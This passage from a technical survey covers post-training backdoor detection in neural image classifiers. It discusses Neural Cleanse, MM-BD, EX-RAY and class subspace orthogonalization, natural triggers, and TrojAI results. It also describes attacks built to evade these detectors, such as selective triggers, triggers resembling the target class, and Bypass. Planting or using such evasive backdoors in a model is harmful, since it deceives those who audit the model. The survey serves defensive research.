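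MM-BD needs no clean images and no guess about the type of trigger, because it never reconstructs one. It assumes that the attack works reliably enough to distort the outputs and that the other classes provide a fair comparison. The paper also assumes that the defender has no clean classifier for the same task. It notes that clean classifiers would make the problem easier, since the defender could use them to set the threshold directly.

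### A threshold of one half for two-class models

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) does not compare classes with each other. Two-class models are common, for instance in disease diagnosis and in sorting reviews into positive and negative. The paper's score, expected transferability, is a proportion between 0 and 1, so it does not grow with image size as a trigger norm does.

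Suppose we find the smallest change that makes the classifier switch its label for a picture $x$ of class $i$, then apply that change to other pictures of class $i$. The expected transferability of class $i$ is the share of those other pictures whose labels also switch, averaged over many choices of $x$. In a clean model, the smallest change is usually specific to $x$ and has little effect on other pictures. If the other class is the target of a backdoor, the smallest change tends to be the trigger, which works on nearly every picture.

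The threshold comes from a short argument about two pictures $X$ and $Y$ drawn independently from the class. Let $P_{MT}$ be the probability that each picture's change works on the other, and $P_{NT}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the change works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. The probability that the change for $X$ works on $Y$ is therefore

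$$ET = P_{MT} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - P_{MT} - P_{NT}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{MT} - P_{NT})$$

The score exceeds one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The score is 0.2 when $P_{MT}$ is 0.1 and $P_{NT}$ is 0.7, and 0.94 when $P_{MT}$ is 0.9 and $P_{NT}$ is 0.02.

This identity holds for any classifier, clean or not. Using it to detect backdoors also requires $P_{NT}$ to be above one half for clean models, and Xiang and colleagues say only that this is likely. They base this on evidence that a single change which fools a classifier on many pictures generally has to be much larger than one made for a single picture. They also prove that $P_{MT}$ shrinks to zero as the search gets closer to the true smallest change, and that one half is a strict upper limit for clean models in a simplified setting with a linear classifier. For real networks, the support for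 the threshold is experimental, and they report that the same value worked on six image datasets.

The detector repeats the search for each picture from random starting points until further searches add no new pictures to the set that switches. It needs a small set of clean pictures from each class but no other models. Because it tests each class separately, it also works when both classes are targets, and it extends to models with more than two classes.

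The detector can still miss a backdoor or flag a clean model. The search will not find a planted trigger that is much larger than the smallest change needed for a typical picture, so the score can stay low. A clean model could score above one half if it has one small pattern that works on most pictures of a class, like the patch that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16.

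## Why some classes of a clean model are easy to trigger

Trigger norms differ a good deal even between classes that have no backdoor. The outlier tests described so far all assume that the classes of a clean model are alike, so they treat an unusually small norm as needing a special explanation. In the traffic-sign model published with the Neural Cleanse code on GitHub, 21 of the 43 classes have norms below 55.5 or above 73.4, and the backdoor accounts for only one of them.

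### What sets the norm of an innocent class

A rough calculation shows where the differences come from. To force a picture into another class, a patch has to close the gap between the raw scores of the two classes. If every patched pixel closes it by the same amount, then

$$\text{norm} \approx \frac{\text{score gap}}{\text{gap closed per pixel}}$$

If the gap is 12 and each pixel narrows it by 0.2, the patch needs 60 pixels. If each pixel narrows it by 0.6, the patch needs 20. Real networks are not this simple, but both the gap and the effect per pixel vary between classes for reasons unrelated to any attack.

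The gap depends on how far the other classes lie from the candidate class. Neural Cleanse requires its pattern to work on more than 99% of the pictures, so the pictures farthest from the candidate class largely determine the norm. A speed-limit sign may need only a few changed pixels to be classified as another speed limit, but the same pattern also has to work on arrows and stop signs.

How much of the gap each pixel closes depends on how compact the class's features are. If the network recognises a class by one small, distinctive mark, a patch that imitates the mark is enough to trigger the class. The mark need not be part of the object. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. The classifier could then label a military base with a football pitch as a school, and an adversary could build a pitch to cause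 this error.

They also looked for such shortcuts in a real classifier of satellite images, which sorts places into about 60 types with 67% accuracy. They tested whether its error rate within a type changed with things that should not matter, such as cloud cover, month or time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest by 14.3 standard errors. The classifier also made markedly fewer errors on military facilities between 30° and 60° east than on those elsewhere. The researchers picked the most extreme of many possible time windows and longitude bands, which inflates such differences, but chance alone would not produce one of 14 standard errors. However, the experiment counted errors of any kind, whereas a trigger has to push pictures into one particular class. The researchers also ran no backdoor detector on the model,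 so it is still a hypothesis that these shortcuts cause false alarms.

Yang and colleagues point out that when a detector scores classes by the model's confidence, a class that is easy to tell from all the others can get an extreme score without any attack. The same separation tends to make a class's trigger norm larger, because the patch has a wider gap to close. Such a class has a small norm only if its features are strong enough to make up for this.

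Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, describe easy classes geometrically in *Training with More Confidence*. A picture with only three pixels can be seen as a point in space. A trigger that fixes the value of the third pixel moves every picture onto the same plane. If the network assigns that whole plane to one class, the pattern works as a trigger, even if nobody planned it. The paper attributes such regions to activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. When a neuron's inputs all fall on one piece, the neuron behaves linearly, which makes these regions more likely. Because training involves chance, runs with similar accuracy can differ in whether they contain such a region, so the easy class in one clean model may be ordinary in another with the same data and architecture.

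### The aeroplane trigger

*Pick your Poison*, by Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum, shows what a trigger for a class without a backdoor can look like. They ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 classifier and recovered a pattern that the attacker had not planted. The pattern resembled an aeroplane, and the network labelled pictures carrying it as aeroplanes.

They connect such patterns to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a clean network on most pictures. Searching for these perturbations minimises the same loss as trigger inversion, so inversion can find one of them instead of the planted trigger. The aeroplane is only one example and was published without its norm, so we can't tell from it how often such a pattern is small enough to raise an alarm.

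Their remedy assumes that a pattern resembling an aeroplane will still trigger the aeroplane class after the model is repaired. They retrain a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted pictures, preserving its accuracy but pushing its internal representations away from the original's. Then they search for a pattern that makes the original predict the target class while the repaired copy still gives the correct label. A planted trigger should fool only the original, whereas a drawing of an aeroplane should fool both models and so score low.

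The trigger in their test was a picture of an apple covering less than 1% of the image. The new score, which discounts natural patterns, ranked models better than Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned training pictures they tried. With 50 poisoned pictures, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.76, meaning it put about one in four pairs of a clean and a backdoored model in the wrong order. On ImageNet, with 4,000 poisoned pictures, its AUC was 0.97, although they trained only three models per setting there.

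### Architecture

The same class can be easy to trigger in one architecture and hard in another. Qiu and colleagues saw both the clean and the backdoored model flagged in two pairs of traffic-sign models. One pair used the 19-layer VGG19 and the other the 101-layer ResNet101. The clean models classified about 99% of test signs correctly, so ordinary testing did not reveal anything unusual.

Depth alone does not explain these false alarms. VGG19, the shallowest of the four architectures, produced the only pair that Neural Cleanse classified correctly on CIFAR-10. But the two deepest networks, with 150 and 152 layers, stayed below the cutoff on traffic signs whether or not they were backdoored.

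Depth does seem to affect the recovered triggers. The planted triggers were a white square and a white triangle, each of about 36 pixels. As the networks got deeper, the pattern recovered for the target class looked less like the planted shape and more like a picture from that class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that complex networks extract more abstract features, which makes the search harder. The backdoors worked on more than 99% of pictures in all eight backdoored models, so each one had a pattern of about 36 pixels that met the scanner's requirement. If the search stops at a pattern that resembles the target class instead, it reports too large a norm, and the backdoored class looks like an ordinary one.

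The anomaly index can mislead when most of a clean model's norms are close together, because the MAD is then small. Suppose nine classes have norms of 58, 59, 60 and so on up to 66, and the tenth has a norm of 52. The tenth is only 15% below the median, but its index is 2.6, so the scanner raises an alarm. The overall level of the norms doesn't affect the index, which measures each norm's distance from the median relative to the MAD. If a change of architecture doubled every norm or added 20 pixels to each, the index would stay the same.

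### Clean models that fooled half the teams

IARPA's detection programme, TrojAI, gave many research teams the same models to judge. To find clean models that were hard for detectors in general, Reese and colleagues took each team's best submission and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had called backdoored.

Over the first twelve test rounds, this was 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share ranged from 1 of 108 in Round 11 to 36 of 252 in Round 5, and was between 4% and 14% in most rounds. Several teams giving the same wrong answer suggests that something about the model caused it, although detectors built on similar ideas can also share a weakness.

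The programme's analysts then looked for training settings that the misjudged models had in common. For each setting, they compared these models with 10,000 random groups of the same number of clean models, and counted the setting as significant if the misjudged group stood out more than 95% of the random ones. In Round 4, which used image classifiers, the only significant setting was the strength of adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered, within a fixed limit, to fool the network. The misjudged models tended to have the largest limit. In Round 5, which used text classifiers, adversarial training was significant again, and so was the training data. Half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven collections in use.

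The Round 4 result is weak evidence because it rests on only six misjudged models, and a test at the 95% level will flag about one irrelevant setting in twenty by chance. The repeat in Round 5 makes adversarial training more credible as a cause, but the trend did not appear in every round, and many models with strong adversarial training caused no trouble. Reese and colleagues say they have not established a causal link, and they leave open whether the grocery reviews made the models vulnerable or merely differed from the detectors' usual data.

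### Searching clean traffic-sign models for triggers

A second experiment in the programme searched directly for natural triggers. The Round 11 models classified synthetic traffic signs pasted onto background scenes in 256×256-pixel images. Some of the planted triggers were polygons on the sign, and others were filters over the whole image. For each clean and backdoored model, the analysts optimised patches to make the model mislabel signs in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes in the corner of the background and three on the sign itself. The smallest patch on the sign covered 5–15% of it, like the planted polygons. The analysts repeated each attack five times from different starting points.

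A 48-pixel square in the background worked almost everywhere, because the network treated it as the main sign in the picture. A 16-pixel square in the same place usually succeeded on less than 20% of pictures. Small patches on the sign succeeded more often, and overall, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models.

Only backdoored models had small on-sign patches that succeeded on more than 80% of pictures, and many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent it to the attacker's chosen label. After the analysts removed the patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, no small on-sign patch succeeded on more than 80% of pictures, whereas the planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time.

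The analysts also replaced the optimised patches with black ones, random noise and a sign that was not in the model's training data. When placed on the original sign at the smallest size, the noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded on less than 10% of pictures. Black patches occasionally did better, perhaps because they hide part of the original sign. The optimised patches worked best in every position and at every size, so the effect comes mainly from what the patch shows rather than what it covers.

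Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of attack and that natural vulnerabilities did not interfere with the programme's scores. This is convincing for Round 11, but only one clean model in 108 had fooled half of the teams in that round. An experiment on those models can't explain the 11 of 144 in Round 3 or the 7 of 50 in Round 1. The 80% limit does not hold everywhere either, since the small patch that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16 exceeded it. The Round 11 models had defences of varying strength against adversarial examples, which may partly explain why their natural triggers were weaker.

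### How easy classes cause both kinds of error

An easy class can raise a false alarm in a clean model, and several easy classes can hide a real backdoor target. The table shows three invented ten-class models at the usual cutoff of 2.

| Trigger norms | Backdoor | Index of the smallest norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70, 74, 80 | none | 2.8 | false alarm |
| 22, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70, 74, 80 | class with norm 22 | 3.5 | caught |
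| 22, 26, 30, 36, 60, 62, 65, 70, 74, 80 | class with norm 22 | 1.6 | missed |

The last two models have the same backdoor, but in the third, three classes that the attacker did not target also happen to be easy to trigger. The median is still 61, but the scaled MAD rises from 11 to 24, and the target no longer stands out. The same failure occurs when a model has several target classes, but here the attacker planted only one.

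A single easy class is not enough to hide the target in this way, but it can cause the scanner to name the wrong class. Suppose the easy class has a norm of 30, the target has a norm of 40, and the other eight classes range from 55 to 80. The easy class then has an index of 2.8 and the target 1.9, so the scanner correctly flags the model but names the easy class. A defender who then retrains the model to ignore the recovered pattern leaves the backdoor in place.

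Tests that fit a distribution to the model's own scores, such as L-RED, have a similar weakness. An easy class left in the fit stretches the upper tail, so the target's score looks less unusual. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes both errors for detectors of backdoors in language models, where strong natural features in other classes can produce scores comparable to the target's. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose class subspace orthogonalization, which suppresses a class's own features during the search.

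### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

So far this discussion has counted every flag on a clean model as an error, but Wang and colleagues treated such flags as a useful warning when Neural Cleanse flagged 23 classes with no planted backdoor in a face recogniser. That is reasonable for someone who intends to use the model and can retrain it. The scanner has found a small pattern that forces pictures into the class, and the owner would want to know about it whether or not anyone planted it.

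*Training with More Confidence* calls natural trojans a severe threat alongside injected ones, because an attacker can recover the pattern by trigger inversion and then use it. The paper tested such patterns on four models trained on clean data, with patches covering 2% to 12% of the image. The average success rate was 88% and 72% on two CIFAR-10 models and 72% and 54% on two models trained on TrojAI data. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones. They found 315 in their 56 downloaded models, and existing scanners could detect at most 65 of them.

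This view suits the question of whether a model is safe to use where strangers can alter its inputs, but it fits poorly with an outlier test. In the published traffic-sign model, the median class needs a pattern covering about 6% of the image, which is in the middle of the range of patch sizes above, so by that standard an ordinary class already has a natural trojan. A model whose classes all had norms of about 15 would be very easy to attack, but the anomaly index would not flag it because no class would stand out. The risk of exploitation is better judged by the norms themselves and by how reliably the patterns work, including in the physical world, where an attacker cannot paste pixels wherever they like.

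Rejecting every model with a natural trigger would also leave few models to choose from. *Training with More Confidence* proposes a training method meant to prevent such triggers. Across its four models, the method lowered the average success rate from 71% to 41%, but also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

Someone checking whether a supplier tampered with a model needs to exclude natural triggers, because flagging a clean model wrongly accuses the supplier, even if the weakness is real. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" for this reason, since "trojan" implies deliberate manipulation. TrojAI labelled its models by how they were made, so its false positive rates measure how often scanners wrongly suggest tampering. A benchmark that labelled models by whether an attack on them worked would count some of the same flags as correct.

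*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and Ma, 2021) tests whether a suspicious trigger is natural or planted. It finds the smallest set of internal features that separates the victim class from the target class, and compares it with the features that the trigger activates. If the two sets differ, it treats the backdoor as injected. If they match, the trigger is probably just imitating the target class, as the CIFAR-10 aeroplane did. Liu, Shen and Ma developed the test because existing scanners could produce hundreds of false positives on collections of thousands of models. The test works only if the attacker's trigger looks nothing like the target class. An attacker who planted a small aeroplane as the trigger for the aeroplane class would have a good chance of passing.

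## Removing a class's own features from its score

EX-RAY examines a trigger after a scanner has found it, while class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), by Yang and colleagues, changes the search itself. With CSO, the scanner searches for a pattern that makes the model predict a class without using that class's own features. The scanner still compares the classes of a single model and needs no reference models.

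A target class's score comes from both the planted trigger and the class's intrinsic features, while the other classes' scores come from intrinsic features alone. Suppressing those features during the search should remove most of an easy clean class's score but leave the part of a target class's score that comes from the trigger. That would reduce both kinds of error that easy classes cause.

### The linear case

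Yang and colleagues first work through a linear classifier. It describes each picture by a vector $y$ and gives class $k$ the raw score, or logit, $w_k^\top y$, where $w_k$ holds the class's weights. A simple detector finds the largest logit that an input of length 1 can produce for each class:

$$l_k = \max_{\lVert y \rVert_2 = 1} w_k^\top y = \lVert w_k \rVert_2$$

Among inputs of limited length, the one that maximizes the logit of class $k$ points in the same direction as the class's weights, so the maximum logit $l_k$ is the length of the weight vector. Without the limit, scaling up the input would raise the logit without bound. The detector raises an alarm if the largest $l_k$ is an outlier, but a clean class with strong features can have a longer weight vector than the backdoor's target class.

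The derivation assumes that a clean class's weights are a sum of its own training pictures $y_i^{(k)}$ with multipliers $\gamma_i \geq 0$. The target class $t$ has the same kind of sum plus a multiple of a picture $b$ that carries the trigger and comes from another class:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i^{(k)} \qquad\qquad w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i^{(t)} + \alpha b$$

The repaired detector accepts only inputs that are orthogonal to every training picture of the class it is testing, which means that $y^\top y_i^{(k)} = 0$ for all $i$. For a clean class, every term of the sum is then zero, so $l_k = 0$. For the target class, the sum also vanishes but the triggered picture remains. Only the part of $b$ that is perpendicular to the class's own pictures, $b_\perp$, can contribute, so

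$$l_t = \alpha \lVert b_\perp \rVert_2 > 0$$

This requires that $b$ is not itself a combination of the target class's pictures.

The table shows an invented example with four features. The first three are typical of classes A, B and C, and the fourth is the trigger. The attacker has added a triggered picture of class C, with features (0, 0, 1, 2), to class B.

| Class | Weights | Largest logit | After removing own features |
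|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean and easy | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6.0 | 0 |
| B, target | (0, 3, 1, 2) | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C, clean | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |

The original detector ranks class A as the most suspicious, and the repaired one ranks class B first.

Yang and colleagues say the assumption about the weights holds for linear support vector machines and multi-class perceptrons, two standard ways of training a linear classifier. The usual multi-class perceptron does not satisfy it. After each mistake, it adds the picture to the weights of the correct class and subtracts it from those of the class it wrongly predicted. In the example, the triggered picture of class C looks like class C, so learning it would also change C's weights to (0, 0, 2, −2). Removing C's own feature then leaves a score of 2.0, nearly as high as the target's 2.2. Their argument is a reason the method might work, but the scores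 of clean classes need not fall to zero even in a linear model.

### The version for deep networks

In a deep network, intrinsic features are patterns of activation inside the model, so the scanner has to estimate them. Let $g(x)$ be the activations at the last convolutional layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. For each class $t$, the scanner learns a mask $v_t$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each activation. It uses a few clean pictures of the class and minimises

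$$\sum_x \Big[\, \ell\big(t, h(g(x) \odot v_t)\big) - \ell\big(t, h(g(x) \odot (1 - v_t))\big) \Big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The first loss is small if the activations inside the mask are enough to recognise the class. The second is large if the activations outside it are not.

The scanner then measures how closely a picture $x'$ with a candidate trigger resembles the class:

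$$C_t(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(g(x'),\ v_t \odot g(x)\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ clean pictures of class $t$. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Negative values are set to zero so that the search isn't rewarded for activations opposite to the class's. Without this cut-off, Yang and colleagues detected a sticker attack in 70% of runs instead of 96%.

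Neural Cleanse with the penalty minimises

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + \mu\, C_t(x')$$

with $\mu = 0.01$, and compares trigger norms as before. A pattern that looks like an aeroplane now costs more in the search for the aeroplane class, whereas a planted white square costs little. The same penalty fits other detectors. In MM-BD, the search maximises the margin minus 400 times the penalty.

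### Detection rates and false alarms

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and PT-RED, the detector from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They scanned each model from their comparison of baselines, described earlier, five times. Each detector kept its published settings, so the cutoff for Neural Cleanse was still 2. The penalty used ten clean pictures per class.

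The table gives the share of runs in which each detector flagged a clean model, and the share in which it found a backdoor and named the right target class. The detection figures are averages over all the attacks in the paper's main results, which cover 19 settings on CIFAR-10, 16 on traffic signs and 15 on TinyImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: detected | Traffic signs: false alarms | Traffic signs: detected | TinyImageNet: false alarms | TinyImageNet: detected |
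|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 48% | 38% | 57% | 90% | 61% |
| with penalty | 30% | 63% | 26% | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 51% | 58% | 46% | 0% | 50% |
| with penalty | 28% | 60% | 34% | 59% | 0% | 65% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 46% | 24% | 55% | 22% | 56% |
| with penalty | 4% | 76% | 14% | 81% | 12% | 78% |

With the penalty, the average detection rate rose in all nine comparisons, and the false alarm rate fell in seven of them. A looser threshold would have raised both rates, so the penalty must have improved the scores. MM-BD improved the most. Neural Cleanse still flagged 72% of clean runs on TinyImageNet, where the defender needs a different cutoff as well as a better search.

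The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on detection. MM-BD's false alarm rate fell by ten percentage points, or 5 of 50 runs, on each collection. A single clean model that the old version flagged from all five starting points could account for that. Because the rate fell on all three collections, chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the change, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

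The false alarm rate also depends on the penalty's weight. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD's rate was 16% with a weight of 100, 4% with 400 and 10% with 800. A defender without clean models cannot tell which weight gives the fewest false alarms. Yang and colleagues chose the weights so that the penalty roughly balanced the detector's own objective, which a defender can do with the suspect model alone.

In these attacks, the share of poisoned pictures was deliberately low. When Yang and colleagues raised it to 10% for four of the subtler attacks on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was between 66% and 98% for plain MM-BD and between 88% and 100% for the version with the penalty. The penalty therefore helps most against weak backdoors.

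They also designed an attack with a more selective trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some pictures from classes outside the attack but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to respond to it only on the source class. For a sticker attack with one source class in CIFAR-10, this reduced detection by MM-BD with the penalty from 96% to 70%, and tripling the number of these pictures reduced it to 46%.

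### When the clean pictures do not cover the class

The linear argument requires inputs orthogonal to all of a class's training pictures, and there may be none to search. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures with 3,072 pixel values each, so for a linear classifier the pictures would almost certainly span the whole input space, and no input of length 1 would be orthogonal to all of them.

A defender with ten pictures per class has the opposite problem, because the pictures span at most ten directions. Features missing from them are not penalized and can still give a clean class a high score. Yang and colleagues varied the number of pictures for MM-BD on CIFAR-10. With one picture per class, the false alarm rate was 30%, about twice that of plain MM-BD, which needs no pictures. It was 8% with five pictures, 4% with ten and zero with a hundred. Some of that variation is noise, but a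 defender with only one or two clean pictures per class is probably better off without the penalty.

Shrinking the scores of clean classes does not by itself prevent false alarms, because the anomaly index measures how far a class's score is from the others relative to their spread. The method helps prevent false alarms on a clean model only if it shrinks an easy class's gap from the other classes by a larger proportion than it shrinks the differences among them.

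### When the trigger shares the class's features

The target class's remainder is the part of the triggered picture perpendicular to the class's own features. If the cosine between the triggered picture and those features is 0.8, the remainder is 60% of the picture's full size. If the trigger lies entirely within those features, the remainder is zero.

Yang and colleagues measured this overlap on CIFAR-10. In the deepest layer, pictures with the sticker trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.32 with the target class's intrinsic features, compared with 0.56 between the target class's own pictures. For Bpp, an attack that reduces the colour depth of the whole picture, the figures were 0.63 and 0.73. Bpp was also the hardest attack to detect when every class was a source, and MM-BD with the penalty detected it in 36% of runs. The overlap is probably not the only reason Bpp was hard to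 detect, because poisoning more pictures raised detection to 88%.

They then built an attack that violates the assumption. The target class was "dog", and the trigger consisted of 8×8 crops from a small picture of a dog's face, blended into pictures of other classes. At the strongest blend, the triggered pictures had an average cosine of 0.64 with the dog class's features, against 0.67 for real dogs. MM-BD with the penalty still detected 90% of these backdoors. This is better than the linear argument predicts, and the paper does not explain it. The paper also gives no figures for plain MM-BD on these models, so the penalty may not have helped, and the margin may have been extreme enough to be detected despite it.

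An older attack, Bypass, trains the network to make the internal activations of triggered and clean pictures indistinguishable. Plain MM-BD detected none of these backdoors, and the version with the penalty detected 40%.

### Checking the trigger afterwards

Symmetric feature differencing, the method inside EX-RAY, compares the same two things, trigger features and class features, but only after the inversion. For a picture $x_v$ of the victim class $V$ and a picture $x_t$ of the target class $T$, it finds the smallest mask $M$ such that swapping the masked activations also swaps the labels:

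$$h\big(M \odot g(x_v) + (1-M) \odot g(x_t)\big) = V$$
$$h\big((1-M) \odot g(x_v) + M \odot g(x_t)\big) = T$$

Here $g$ stops at an inner layer that the defender chooses. In practice, Liu and colleagues optimise one mask over many pairs of pictures and allow values between 0 and 1. They compute a mask $M_1$ for the victim and target classes, and a second mask $M_2$ for victim pictures with and without the recovered trigger. They treat the trigger as natural if

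$$\operatorname{sum}\big(\min(M_1, M_2)\big) > \beta \cdot \min\big(\operatorname{sum}(M_1), \operatorname{sum}(M_2)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the masks add up to 10 and 4, their overlap to 3.5, and $\beta$ is 0.8, the trigger counts as natural because 3.5 exceeds 3.2. A trigger also counts as natural if each mask can do the other's job in at least 80% of the swaps.

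Both equations are needed because a natural trigger can work by hiding the victim class's features instead of adding the target's. On one set of models, EX-RAY kept 157 correct alarms using only the second equation and 198 using both, with 19 false alarms either way.

Those models came from Round 2 of TrojAI. The table gives the results for polygon triggers in three rounds. ABS is a scanner that chooses likely target classes from the behaviour of individual neurons before it inverts triggers.

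| Scanner and round | Clean models | False alarms before | False alarms after | Backdoors caught before | Backdoors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, Round 2 | 552 | 218 | 19 | 254 | 198 |
| ABS, Round 3 | 504 | 208 | 46 | 235 | 200 |
| ABS, Round 4 | 504 | 355 | 53 | 137 | 105 |
| Neural Cleanse, Round 2 | 552 | 332 | 73 | 180 | 127 |

EX-RAY can only remove alarms, and in every row it removes some correct ones too. This is still worthwhile for a defender who expects few backdoors. In Round 2, ABS caught 254 of 276 backdoored models. If one scanned model in ten had a backdoor, EX-RAY would raise the share of ABS's alarms that are correct from 21% to 70%.

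The starting point makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, because Liu and colleagues deliberately let ABS accept large triggers, which produces more true and false alarms. The competition's hidden test models give a fairer comparison. On those models, the filter raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in Round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4. It therefore improved the ranking of models as well as the number of alarms at one threshold.

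A filter also allows the first scanner to be less strict, which can raise detection. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, tested this on composite backdoors, whose triggers combine ordinary objects, such as a butterfly next to a cat. With its best limit on trigger size, ABS caught 71 of 100 backdoored models and flagged 45 of 100 clean ones. With a limit of half the picture, followed by the filter, it caught 92 and flagged 21.

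EX-RAY misclassifies both natural and planted triggers when two classes look too similar or a trigger resembles a class's own features too closely. In one clean TrojAI model, two traffic signs looked so alike that small arbitrary changes turned one into the other. The recovered trigger resembled neither sign, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

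An attacker can cause the second kind of failure by using a piece of a target-class picture as the trigger, but a small piece is not enough. Liu and colleagues used pieces of dog pictures as triggers for the class "dog" in CIFAR-10 models. EX-RAY detected all ten models with an 80-pixel trigger and all ten with 120 pixels, but only eight with 160 and five with 200. The 200-pixel trigger covered a fifth of the picture and caused even clean models to classify 70% of pictures as "dog", so the backdoor gained the attacker little.

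They also trained a model to make the activations of triggered pictures resemble those of the target class. As they strengthened this training, the false alarm rate on 20 clean models rose from 0% to 65%, while the filter continued to catch the backdoored model. The attack cannot have changed the clean models, so false alarms presumably rose because the filter needed looser settings to keep catching the backdoor. The strongest usable version of the attack also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

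### Separating benign features for the whole model

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, use a single mask for all classes to separate benign activations, which lead to correct predictions, from the rest. Their method, BTI-DBF, then trains a generator to alter pictures so that their benign activations change little and the others change a lot. This avoids a separate search for every class.

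BTI-DBF selects the class that the altered pictures fall into most often. A clean model has such a class too, so Yang and colleagues found that the method flagged every clean model. They added a threshold on that class's share of the predictions. When they required more than an even share, BTI-DBF still flagged all clean runs on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 32% on TinyImageNet. A threshold of 100% lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 60%, but detection of the sticker attack on all classes fell from 72% to 12%.

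*BAN*, by a different group (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), traces another weakness to the mask. BTI-DBF learns the mask by minimising the loss with the activations the mask selects minus the loss with the rest, and nothing limits the mask's size. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that the mask therefore fills with ones, which leaves no activations for the backdoor part, and they add a penalty on its size. However, the mask need not fill with ones, because leaving misleading activations out of it can raise the second loss and so lower the total.

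The same objection applies to CSO, whose mask objective has the same form and also lacks a size penalty. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that CSO's masks did not all fill with ones. When they replaced the separate masks with one mask for all classes, detection of the selective sticker attack fell from 70% to 36%. If all the masks had been full of ones, the two versions would have been identical.

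BAN also uses classification errors as its evidence of a backdoor. It multiplies the network's weights by factors close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures, and then classifies those pictures using only the activations outside the mask. In a backdoored model, the errors tend to fall in the target class, and accuracy drops sharply. In the clean models that the paper shows, the mask made no difference to accuracy. BAN raises an alarm when enough errors go to one class, so it does not need the other classes to have similar scores. The defender must still decide how many errors are enough.

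## Thresholds taken from clean reference models

Most of the detectors described so far compare each class with the other classes of the same model. A defender who trains or collects clean models for the same task can compare the suspect model with those instead. If a trigger needs at least 30 pixels to force signs into any class of any of 20 clean traffic-sign classifiers, a suspect that needs only 16 for one class looks unusual, whatever the trigger sizes for its other 42 classes.

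Thresholds taken from clean reference models avoid two failures of the anomaly index. In a two-class model the index is always 0.67, but a norm of 12 still stands out if clean models for the same two classes have norms of about 60 and 70. An attacker who plants backdoors in half of the classes distorts the suspect model's median and MAD, but not the norms of the defender's clean models.

### Building the reference set

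The defender trains several models on clean data with the same classes, image size and architecture as the suspect model, varying only random factors such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. The defender then runs the same scan on each model and uses the scores to set a threshold. The defender scans the suspect last, because someone who already knows its score may be tempted to choose the threshold that gives the expected answer.

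The suspect model and the reference models should be scanned in the same way, including the number of random starting points. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for the aeroplane class in a CIFAR-10 model and ran Neural Cleanse on it. About 60% of the runs recovered something close to the rectangle, and the other 40% found a pattern that probably represents a wing. A defender can run the search several times and keep the smallest pattern, but must then do the same for every reference model, since extra runs can only lower the smallest norm found. The number of clean pictures also affects the result. For triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoored models with all 50,000 training pictures and 20% with one picture per class.

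Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) point out in *CBD* that a defender with enough data to train accurate clean models could use one of them instead of the suspect model. They therefore train their reference models on a small set of held-out images and accept lower accuracy. The objection is weaker when the defender wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model, or has many models for one task to check. In the second case, the work of building the reference set is also spread over all the scans.

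Reference models can take a long time to train and scan. For the face recogniser with 1,283 people, scanning 19 reference models with Neural Cleanse would take about 99 hours, or 25 with the faster two-stage scan. Training the models takes additional time; Qiu and colleagues needed about an hour to train a single well-converged ResNet50.

### One threshold per model or a baseline per class

The simplest rule is to reduce each model to one number, such as its smallest trigger norm or its anomaly index, and compare the suspect model's number with those of the clean models. The defender can also record the trigger norms that clean models usually have for each class.

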